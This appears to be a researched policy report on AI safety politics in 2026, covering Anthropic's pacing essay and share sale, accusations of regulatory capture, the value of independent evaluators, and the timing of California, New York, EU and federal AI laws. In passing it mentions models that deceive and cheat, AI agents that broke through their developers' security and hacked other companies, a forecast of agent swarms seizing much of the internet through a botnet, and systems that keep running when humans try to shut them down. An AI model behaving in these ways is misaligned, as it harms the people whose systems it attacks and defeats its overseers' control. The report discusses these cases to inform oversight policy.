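Anthropic is the main company accused of exaggeration, largely because its chief executive, Amodei, called for a slowdown about two months before its shares began trading. He published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. Anthropic made its plans for a share sale public on 26 October, and trading began on 19 November. The company was worth $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026).

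The essay gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mostly because it was helping to build its successors. The second is the break-in at Hugging Face. Amodei thinks that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents with the same faults could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

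He says a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones. He compares studying those models for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive and cheat, so researchers could now make good use of an extra year or two.

Amodei proposes three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Banks sometimes have supervisors who work on site in this way. Anthropic committed to this step on its own.
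2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would have to help, because some of this coordination may be illegal under competition law.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, with ways to verify that everyone complies.

The Anthropic co-founder quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* wants laws, but argues that companies should set voluntary standards in the meantime because legislation is slow.

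The timing is suspicious only if the essay was likely to make the shares more valuable, which isn't clear. A warning that a product is extremely powerful may attract investors, but a promise to improve it more slowly may put them off. Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* said at the time that investors were more likely to be put off, and that the banks handling the sale might have to lower the price or postpone it. Altman said that OpenAI wouldn't sell shares that year because it would be "ill-advised" given the safety concerns, though OpenAI had already hinted that it wouldn't be ready.

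Companies that sell shares also have a legal reason to mention every danger. John Coffee, an expert on securities law at Columbia, explained that approved disclosures limit a company's liability for fraud if disaster strikes. Anthropic's filing has 93 pages on risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Those pages are weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe, since lawyers would probably have wanted such a warning anyway.

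Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reports that Anthropic told investors in the same filing that it might face investigations, selective enforcement, or worse treatment in government contracts and staff visas because of its views. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over being labeled a supply-chain risk, but said it expected to keep speaking out. If it had wanted only to please investors, a message that didn't antagonize the president would have been easier.

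Amodei also continued his warnings after the sale. Eleven days after trading began, he published the sequel, which outlined a law with speed limits that would bind his own company. This counts somewhat against the idea that the warnings were a sales pitch, but he and his staff still own a great deal of stock. His net worth rose from just over $14 billion to $22.7 billion by the end of the first day of trading. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, but they are not obliged to.

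### The accusations and the replies

David Sacks, who was Trump's adviser on AI, has been saying for longer than most critics that AI's dangers are exaggerated. In May 2025 he accepted that loss of control and mass unemployment were "legitimate things to worry about", but said Anthropic was hyping them without evidence and had an agenda. That October he accused the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a partisan article celebrating Sacks, collects these remarks.

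By August 2026 Sacks was saying that Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted an AI version of FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. He called the idea a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences, because every model would have to wait its turn for a test. He thinks it would slow American companies, help China and end in "pure regulatory capture".

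Part of this is a sensible warning about how to design regulation. If one office must approve every model, its delays matter, and a large company can afford to wait longer than a small one. But Sacks's complaint that there is "simply no evidence" is out of date. Since he made it, agents have broken into outside companies' computers, and an outsider has measured an acceleration at Anthropic.

Some Republicans in Congress share his suspicion. *Republican Lawmakers Question Big Tech's AI Doomsday Warnings As Regulation Debate Erupts* (Prior, 2026) reports that Representative Brad Knott is wary of big businesses that "leverage big government to suppress competition". Representative Troy Downing, who used to run a technology company, sees a "false sense of urgency" and asks why executives who predict doom don't stop development at their own companies. *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO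 To 'Step Aside'* (Asianet Newsable) reports that Sacks makes the same point more bluntly, telling Amodei to explain how he will make AI safe or "step aside". But Jay Obernolte, the Republican who chairs the House AI task force, wants Congress to act soon, before there is "a Chernobyl moment".

A reasonable answer to Downing's question is that an executive can sincerely want the government to impose a limit that the company won't adopt alone. Suppose two AI companies each earn $10 billion a year if both race. If both slow down, each saves on training and earns $14 billion. If only one slows down, it loses customers and earns $4 billion while its rival earns $18 billion. Each company earns more by racing whatever the other does, so neither will slow down alone, even if both would prefer a slower pace.

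The same example also supports Amodei's critics on the left. In it, the companies earn more when they slow down together, which is why competition law normally forbids such agreements. Wimbish and Dayen, who suspect a financial motive, describe the companies' plan for a self-regulatory body as a cartel in the making. Scherer (2026), in *The SEC Should Block Anthropic’s IPO to Protect the Public*, points to nearly $900 billion in spending commitments in the footnotes to Anthropic's accounts. A company with bills that large might well welcome a pause in training models, the most expensive part of its work, although a pause would not by itself reduce the commitments it has already signed.

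A shared slowdown would therefore suit Anthropic whether its motives are honest or cynical, so the terms of the agreement are better evidence of those motives. Companies would find it harder to fix prices or divide up customers if they could agree only on safety tests and waiting periods, with a public body watching them. The cartel theory becomes much more plausible if they negotiate in private with a broad exemption from competition law.

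In October 2025, Amodei answered the claim that Anthropic wants to crush small rivals. He said that start-ups are among its most important customers and that it had supported California's SB 53, which exempts companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue from most of its duties. Supporting that exemption is consistent with not seeking regulatory capture, but the exemption doesn't help rivals such as Meta or well-funded newcomers. Anthropic also supports restricting chip exports to China, which hinders competitors. Wilcox (2026), in *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom*, adds that Anthropic has cast suspicion on open-weight models, which anyone can download and which compete with its paid ones.

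Newcomer's *David Sacks' Warning About Anthropic Regulatory Pleas Misses the Mark* argues that Anthropic's warnings about AI work as marketing because the company means them. In its account, researchers who worry about AI want to work there, and good researchers make a company rich. This seems closer to the truth than treating the warnings as purely sincere or purely self-interested. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over safety long before they had a trillion-dollar company to protect, and some of its staff give the same warnings with no obvious benefit to themselves. Evan Hubinger, a senior employee, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction above 10%.

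Other critics think the same company is playing down the danger. thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* objects that Amodei has to say careful work can make the risks "very small", because nothing else would justify building the technology. By its own account, Anthropic leads the race partly to set a good example, and its lead makes everyone else hurry. From the opposite direction, Truthout's *The Tech Oligarchs Have Captured Washington* treats September's voluntary White House accord as proof that the industry has already escaped binding rules. Anthropic signed that accord too, so the public record gives some support to both charges against it.

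### Why a motive doesn't settle the matter

Even if every accusation about motives were true, that would not show whether AI is safe or dangerous. Someone who sells fire alarms profits from fear of fire, but fire is still a real danger. A company's motives do affect how much anyone can learn from its claims.

Some arithmetic shows how. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous. An honest company would issue a warning 90% of the time if the model were dangerous and 30% of the time, out of caution, if it weren't. After a warning, the chance of danger is

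0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 43%

Now suppose the company profits from warnings and issues one 90% of the time whatever the truth is. The same calculation leaves the probability at its original 20%, so the warning is evidence of neither danger nor safety. It is therefore a mistake to conclude that AI must be harmless because Anthropic gains from saying otherwise, or that a model must be dangerous because its maker gains from calling it safe.

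An independent test can provide evidence about a model's safety that the company's word can't. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and an evaluator with good access detects a dangerous model 80% of the time and raises a false alarm over a safe one 10% of the time. A positive result raises the chance of danger to 67%, and a negative one lowers it to about 5%. The company's motives don't affect either figure, provided it can't choose what the evaluator sees or publishes.

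That condition is hard to meet, as METR's redacted report on Anthropic shows. Evaluators also have their own interests, since an organisation that looks for danger may find it easier to raise money when there is some. Having several evaluators with different funders and a legal right to publish their main findings would reduce both problems. Even people who distrust Amodei therefore have a good reason to like the first step of his plan, because a company that exaggerates or conceals has more to lose once outsiders can inspect it.

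Outside checks so far, such as the AI Security Institute's tests of Claude Mythos Preview and METR's study of Anthropic, give little support to the charge that present abilities are exaggerated. Neither body tested Amodei's forecast about a botnet, and evaluators can't inspect events that haven't happened, so whether forecasts are exaggerated remains an open question.

### Who shapes the way people talk about AI

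Lobbying can influence which problems lawmakers notice and which solutions they take seriously. Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and Chinmay Deshpande interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen described companies setting the agenda, 13 mentioned direct advocacy, 10 mentioned influence over academics, and nine mentioned companies' control of information. The experts worried mainly that regulatory capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that put too much weight on some goals.

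The experts' main concern was closer to the accusation of minimising than to Sacks's theory that companies want heavy rules. But the study recorded the beliefs of 17 people, and companies' requests have changed a good deal since 2024.

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied what was said publicly in the 2023 and 2024 Senate hearings on AI oversight. The participants came overwhelmingly from the technology industry, and they told stories about AI's past and future that made some kinds of regulation seem natural and others unreasonable. A hearing with mostly industry witnesses can narrow the debate even if every witness is honest, because workers, patients and teachers would have raised other issues.

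Many critics suspect that talk of extinction draws attention away from discrimination, false information and lost jobs. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this idea in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, published in PNAS in 2025. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. They then said how worried they were about various risks.

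The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them more throughout. Worrying more about one danger doesn't seem to make people worry less about another, at least in the minutes after they read a headline.

This is good evidence against a common claim about public opinion, but it barely addresses Jack Stilgoe's complaint about lawmaking. Voters can worry about two things at once, but a Senate committee that spends a morning on superintelligence can't spend the same morning on faulty hospital software, however concerned its members are about both. To find out whether one topic displaces the other, researchers would have to track how legislators use their time, which witnesses they call and which bills they work on. A survey of the public can't measure that.

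## How the dispute has moved the dates of AI laws

Legislators write the date a law takes effect into its text, so that date is easier to find than a committee's attention is to measure. Since 2024, governments have vetoed, passed, postponed and sped up AI laws, and politicians on every side have cited the pace of the technology as their reason.

### California's veto and what replaced it

In 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, a bill for AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm and, from January 2026, to hire an outside auditor every year. Developers would also have needed a way to turn off the models they controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). A new state board would have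 overseen these requirements.

Hinton and Bengio supported California's SB 1047 because they thought models might soon be able to cause mass casualties. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* lists the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and LeCun among the bill's critics. LeCun, who was then at Meta, thought the abilities that supporters feared were far off. OpenAI opposed the bill and said that such rules should be federal. Anthropic, after winning amendments, told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

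Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He wrote in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that he feared it would give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, and that it was "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". But he didn't claim that AI was overhyped, and he agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

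After Newsom vetoed the bill, Google thanked him for "helping California continue to lead", according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). The state's Chamber of Commerce was also grateful, and said the bill would have stifled innovation (CalChamber, 2024). Wiener replied in a statement published by the California State Senate that leading AI experts had helped write the bill, and that the veto left companies with no binding restrictions from American policymakers.

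Newsom asked Li and other experts for the analysis he had found missing, and they reported in June 2025. Exactly a year after the veto, he signed a milder bill by Wiener, SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. According to the Governor of California (2025), the law also protects whistleblowers, lets the attorney general seek civil penalties, and has a state department recommend updates every year. Anthropic endorsed the bill, while OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies that followed comparable federal or European rules as complying with California's.

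Most of SB 1047's duties would have begun on 1 January 2025, so the veto delayed California's first frontier AI law by a year. The veto affected the law's content more than its timing. SB 53 has no shutdown requirement, and legislators dropped a draft requirement for outside audits starting in 2030 before the bill passed.

### Rules for auditors, but no duty to be audited

SB 813, by the state senator Jerry McNerney, brought back independent checks. The nonprofit Fathom sponsored the bill, and a January 2026 version would have set up a state commission on AI standards and safety, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). The final law instead has an existing agency designate "independent verification organisations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. A companion law, AB 1405, requires all AI auditors to register with the state and meet standards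 of independence.

Newsom signed both bills on 9 September 2026. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, had opposed them because national and international auditing standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both bills.

Neither law requires an AI company to hire an auditor. The text of SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), explicitly rules out such a requirement. It gives companies a reason to get an audit voluntarily, because a court may consider the audit if someone sues over harm from a model. But the audit doesn't settle the case, and the law firm Crowell & Moring, in Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, thinks it is unclear how much protection an audit would offer.

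Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic the day before the signing. McNerney linked the two events, saying that "just this week" people had learned of real threats to humanity, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. Coxon's warning may have made the signing more newsworthy, but it can't explain why the law exists, because the bill had been in the legislature since 2025 and the state Senate had already given it final approval on 30 August, by 37 votes to none.

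Events did change what happened next. On 18 September Newsom ordered state officials to work faster.

| Step | Date in the laws | Date after Newsom's order |
|---|---|---|
| Publish criteria for verification organisations | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
| Open the register of auditors | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 |
| Unregistered auditors must stop | 1 January 2029 | 1 January 2029 |
| AI companies must be audited | never | never |

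In the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), Newsom explained his decision by citing agents that had defeated their developers' security and hacked other companies, apparent attempts by individuals to make biological weapons with AI, and calls from industry leaders for a slower pace. No other decision in this history links incidents to dates so clearly in writing. But the order moved only the deadlines for the state's own preparations, by eight and 13 months, and gave AI companies no new or earlier duties.

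News coverage sometimes missed this. NDTV Profit's *Reining In Silicon Valley?* (2026) reported in its headline that California had mandated a kill switch for all new models, but Newsom had only asked experts whether one was feasible. He admitted that the term "means a lot of things, depending on who you talk to", according to ANI's *California Governor issues Executive Order to hasten AI safeguards and “kill-switch” framework*.

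The experts answered in mid-November with recommendations that went well beyond the laws Newsom had just signed. They recommended mandatory state safety standards, with independent testing throughout a model's development. They also proposed cutting the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and suggested that the state, not the companies, might assign auditors, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. A METR employee had told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories to keep getting work.

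Two of the proposals would limit development itself. Officials could order a developer to shut down a model immediately if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of the model. The developer could challenge the order in court but would have to obey it in the meantime unless a judge suspended it, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The state could also cap the use of AI to build its own successors, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

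The bill Newsom vetoed in 2024 included mandatory audits and the ability to shut models down, so he was now promoting much of what he had rejected. He could fairly answer that he had asked for evidence and that it arrived in 2026. He is also widely expected to run for president, and he presented the plan as a contrast with Trump. The recommendations have no legal force. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, will decide whether to sign any that pass.

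### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version would have barred developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and would have taken effect 90 days after the governor signed it. Technology companies and investors lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul to veto or soften it. Alex Bores, who sponsored the bill in the Assembly, argued that companies should have to keep the safety promises they had already made.

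New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it much closer to California's SB 53. The amendments removed the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. They also moved the start date from March 2026 to 1 January 2027, a delay of about nine months. According to WXXI News, developers had to start registering with the state in November 2026.

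New York's final law is later and weaker than the version its legislature voted for. It is still stricter than California's in one respect, because developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours rather than 15 days. It also sets up an office to oversee developers. Illinois has since adopted its own audit law, which adds to the pressure on Congress to set a single standard.

### The attempt to stop the states

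While the states were writing these laws, the industry was asking Congress to block them. In May 2025 the House passed Trump's tax and spending bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Overriding state laws with a national law or order is called preemption. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta backed the clause. Its supporters argued that 50 sets of rules would slow American companies and help China.

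Amodei argued in the New York Times against the ten-year ban on state AI laws, saying it was far too long because AI could change the world fundamentally within two years. But most opponents had other reasons. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors objected to losing their powers. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee worried that the ban would block laws protecting children and musicians, and her compromise with Senator Ted Cruz for a five-year ban fell apart within days. On 1 July 2025 the Senate removed the clause by 99 votes to 1.

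The senators agreed less than the margin suggests. Once the compromise collapsed, the clause had no chance of surviving, and even Cruz, its main advocate, voted to remove it. The vote shows that the largest technology companies can lose in a Republican Senate when governors and child-safety groups oppose them, but it isn't evidence that 99 senators wanted AI regulation, and the same Senate later passed no significant restrictions.

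Trump then tried to do part of the same thing by executive order. In December 2025 he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and he threatened to withhold some federal broadband money. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so SB 53 took effect three weeks later as planned. Hochul also signed the RAISE Act in December. The threat of lawsuits may have discouraged legislators in other states from proposing AI laws, but nobody can count how many they would have proposed.

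### Europe's postponement

The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its duties begin in stages. The European Commission's first draft, from April 2021, mainly covered uses of AI, such as sorting job applications. The release of ChatGPT, a visible advance in capability, led legislators to add duties for general-purpose models.

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. All developers must document their models, and developers of the most powerful ones must also assess and reduce serious risks and report incidents. The Commission can fine developers and, as a last resort, have a model withdrawn from the market. No other law covered here yet lets officials take a dangerous frontier model off sale.

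The start dates for the duties on high-risk uses are now later. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause, arguing that unclear and overlapping rules would hold Europe back. The Commission publicly refused within days, but in November it proposed a delay, saying that the technical standards companies needed to comply weren't ready.

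| Duties | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring, credit and education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first set of duties would have begun, according to the National Law Review. It also banned AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026.

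The companies got most of the delay they had asked for, but that doesn't prove their letter caused it. The standards were late, and enforcing duties that nobody knew how to meet would have been unfair. But industry experts help write European technical standards, and the Commission could have published interim guidance instead of postponing the duties. The missing standards probably gave the Commission a respectable reason to do what companies and several governments already wanted.

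This outcome is awkward for people who think fears about future AI draw attention away from present harms. The postponed duties target the harms that critics such as Stilgoe care about most, including unfair hiring software and faulty medical systems, while the duties for frontier models stayed on schedule. No public record suggests that the Commission traded one set of duties for the other. The frontier model duties also bind far fewer companies, so fewer had a reason to fight them.

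### A voluntary accord in Washington

By mid-September 2026, after Coxon's resignation and the Hugging Face attack, long-standing enemies Senator Sanders and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, had jointly urged the government to slow the AI race, according to Oliphant (2026), in *As Washington freaks out over AI, Trump declares full speed ahead*. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that Cruz called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said that guardrails were needed.

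Trump first rejected new guardrails, writing that the government already had "tremendous criminal and regulatory power" over AI companies and that China would gain from a slowdown. On 29 September he signed the voluntary accord with six technology executives. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, but it contains no enforceable duties and so sets no date for them to begin.

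In Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*, lawyers at WilmerHale contrast the executives' support for self-regulation in Washington with the many AI and privacy bills that Newsom was deciding on in the same days. The accord came soon after both the incidents and the companies' own calls for rules. OpenAI had asked for mandatory national requirements on 9 September and signed a voluntary document 20 days later. It may have accepted what was available while still hoping for a law. Congressional sceptics could use the accord as a reason to wait, and Trump has encouraged them to.

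Even so, the accord changed the debate. A president who had dismissed new guardrails signed on to outside audits within about two weeks. Part of the question for Congress now is whether to require companies to do what they have already promised.

### Congress in December 2026

No broad federal AI safety law had passed by early December. The outgoing Republican Congress mostly promoted AI and declined to restrict it, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). The incoming Democratic majority has many proposals to choose from, and most of those below come from Crowell & Moring's review, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

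| Proposal | Main sponsor | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (Republican) | Require incident reports, audits and safety assessments, and allow emergency orders against a model |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (Democrat) | Make companies able to shut systems down, and let the government order it after certain catastrophic incidents |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Hawley (Republican) and Murphy (Democrat) | Let victims of hacking sue over AI agents |
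| Human Control Over AI Act (planned) | Khanna (Democrat) | Ban models capable of recursive self-improvement until safeguards exist |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (independent) and Casar (Democrat) | Ban superintelligence, and pause advanced development until a new agency exists |

The FRONTIER Act has had the clearest support from both parties, with 11 co-sponsors. It would give the commerce secretary an emergency power to suspend a model's development or use, but only after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The rest of the bill is mostly reporting and auditing. Representative Lori Trahan, its Democratic co-author, has been rewriting it to override only weaker state laws and to add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, according to Lau and colleagues. Obernolte, its Republican author, hadn't agreed to the changes by the start of December, so the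 bill could lose his support.

The Sanders–Casar bill shows how hard it is to write a limit into law. It defines superintelligence partly by the ability to speed up AI research, break into secured systems and keep running when a human tries to shut it down. If METR's findings about Anthropic are right, current models already meet the first criterion, and the Hugging Face agents met the second. Depending on how courts combined the criteria, the ban could cover models that few people would call superintelligent.

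Democrats haven't settled how to organise the work either. Senator John Hickenlooper has proposed a select committee on AI because "there's a perception that we haven't done anything", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. Chuck Schumer, whom Senate Democrats re-elected as leader on 1 December, hasn't said whether he supports one. Some incoming House chairs are lobbying against a similar panel because they want to keep AI within their own committees.

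Trump can veto whatever passes, as McQue (2026) notes in *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*. Overriding him would take a two-thirds majority in each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. With 259 and 56 seats, the Democrats would need at least 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. A bill to pause AI development almost certainly couldn't get that many, but a modest bill could, and Cruz says he hopes the parties can find common ground on catastrophic risk.

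Persuading Trump may therefore be easier than outvoting him. Sanders thinks it is possible because the president "changes his mind every day". Owen Daniels, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, suggests that Democrats tie their proposals to the legislative framework the White House published in March, which includes protecting children and keeping electricity costs down. He told the Associated Press that it would be hard to do this and still satisfy voters with other concerns (WPXI, 4 December).

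That story, among the latest on federal legislation, describes pressure from several sides. Sanders had just called for treating AI development as a national emergency. A new group called Irreplaceable had launched a campaign costing at least $1 million for a halt to all frontier development, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. Lawmakers still hadn't agreed on whether a federal law should override state ones. That matters a great deal for timing because if a weak federal law displaced SB 53 and the RAISE Act, existing duties could end before their replacements began.

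### Public opinion has hardly moved

A large majority of Americans has favoured caution for as long as pollsters have asked.

| Poll | Result |
|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, July 2023 | 72% wanted to slow AI development, 8% to speed it up |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2024 | 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred a careful, controlled approach to racing ahead |
| Axios Harris, 2025 | 77% wanted companies to get AI right, even if that meant slower progress |
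| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

The first two figures come from Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) and TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition*. The AI Policy Institute campaigns for caution, so its wording deserves a close look. In the 2024 poll, for example, the careful option was hard to reject because it mentioned keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* reports the 2025 result, from a question that contrasted care with "rushing". The AP-NORC question is more neutral, which alone could explain its lower figure. The four polls can't show whether concern has risen or fallen, but all found a large majority on the same side.

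In the AP-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of the issue. But few thought either party had an advantage on AI.

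If most voters already wanted caution in 2023, that alone can't explain why politicians hurried in 2026. The issue seems to affect votes more now. In one exit poll from November, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. But the question combined the two, and voters passed more than 40 local measures against data centres, so some of the 56% were probably thinking about electricity bills rather than losing control of a frontier model.

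Voters can want AI slowed down even if today's AI doesn't impress them. According to Axios, most people find it only modestly useful, like a smarter search engine, while many of the people who build it fear that it could destroy humanity.

### What moved the dates

The table compares the best-documented reason for each change in timing with other explanations that fit the dates but have less direct evidence.

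| Decision | Effect on timing | Best-documented reason | Also fits the dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto of SB 1047 | Strict duties never began | Newsom's objections to its design and evidence | Industry opposition |
| SB 53 | Duties from January 2026 | The expert report Newsom had asked for | Faster AI progress in 2025 |
| RAISE Act | About nine months later | Amendments negotiated with the governor | Trump's order against state laws |
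| EU high-risk duties | 12 to 16 months later | Missing technical standards | Companies' campaign for a pause |
| Newsom's September order | State deadlines 8 to 13 months earlier | Incidents and warnings cited in the order | His expected run for president |

Measured capability has had little direct influence on the dates of AI laws or on what they require. Between December 2024 and August 2025, the longest time horizon METR had measured grew more than fivefold. Yet SB 53, which California adopted in September 2025, required less of companies than the bill the governor had vetoed a year earlier. Capability may still have mattered indirectly, since more capable agents made the break-ins of 2026 possible.

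Incidents prompted faster action than analysis did, at least from governors. Newsom acted about two months after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, whereas the response to his request for a trajectory analysis took nine months to write and another three to become law. A break-in is also easier to explain to voters than a rising curve. But an incident seems to speed up whatever is already under way. The auditing laws had already been enacted when Newsom wanted to move faster, so he could bring their deadlines forward. Congress had no comparable law, and the same incidents have so far led to hearings, drafts and a voluntary accord.

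The evidence that lobbying affects AI laws is strongest for delays. Companies wanted SB 1047 vetoed, the RAISE Act softened and the European duties postponed, and they got all three. Their largest defeat was over their largest request, a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which governors and attorneys general of both parties objected to. But these outcomes are weak evidence that lobbying caused them, because officials often had their own reasons. Private correspondence or officials' testimony could show what caused them, but little of either is public. Companies also don't all lobby for the same things. Anthropic supported SB 53, and OpenAI supported SB 813 after opposing SB 1047.

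The midterm elections have changed the agenda for AI legislation but have not yet moved the starting date of any law. The new Democratic majority makes a federal law more likely in 2027, and Democrats will hold 30 governorships, so more states may pass AI laws as California and New York have. In *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), WilmerHale expects the first effects to be hearings, document requests and subpoenas, which don't need the president's signature.

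Nearly every compromise in these disputes has ended in reporting and audits. SB 1047 would have let the state hold developers to a safety standard, whereas SB 53 requires them to describe their own. The RAISE Act lost its ban on risky releases but kept its incident reporting requirement. The accord provides for auditors but sets no limits, and SB 813 regulates auditors without requiring anyone to hire them. Reporting and audits require the least agreement about how fast AI is advancing, and they cost companies so little that some lobby for them.

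This pattern is weak because information changes nothing unless somebody can act on it. If a company reported a dangerous loss of control to California today, within the 15-day deadline, state officials would have no special power to make it stop the model. The European Commission does have such a power. In the United States, the emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act, the shutdown power in California's recommendations and the various limits on recursive self-improvement would fill that gap, but all are still proposals.
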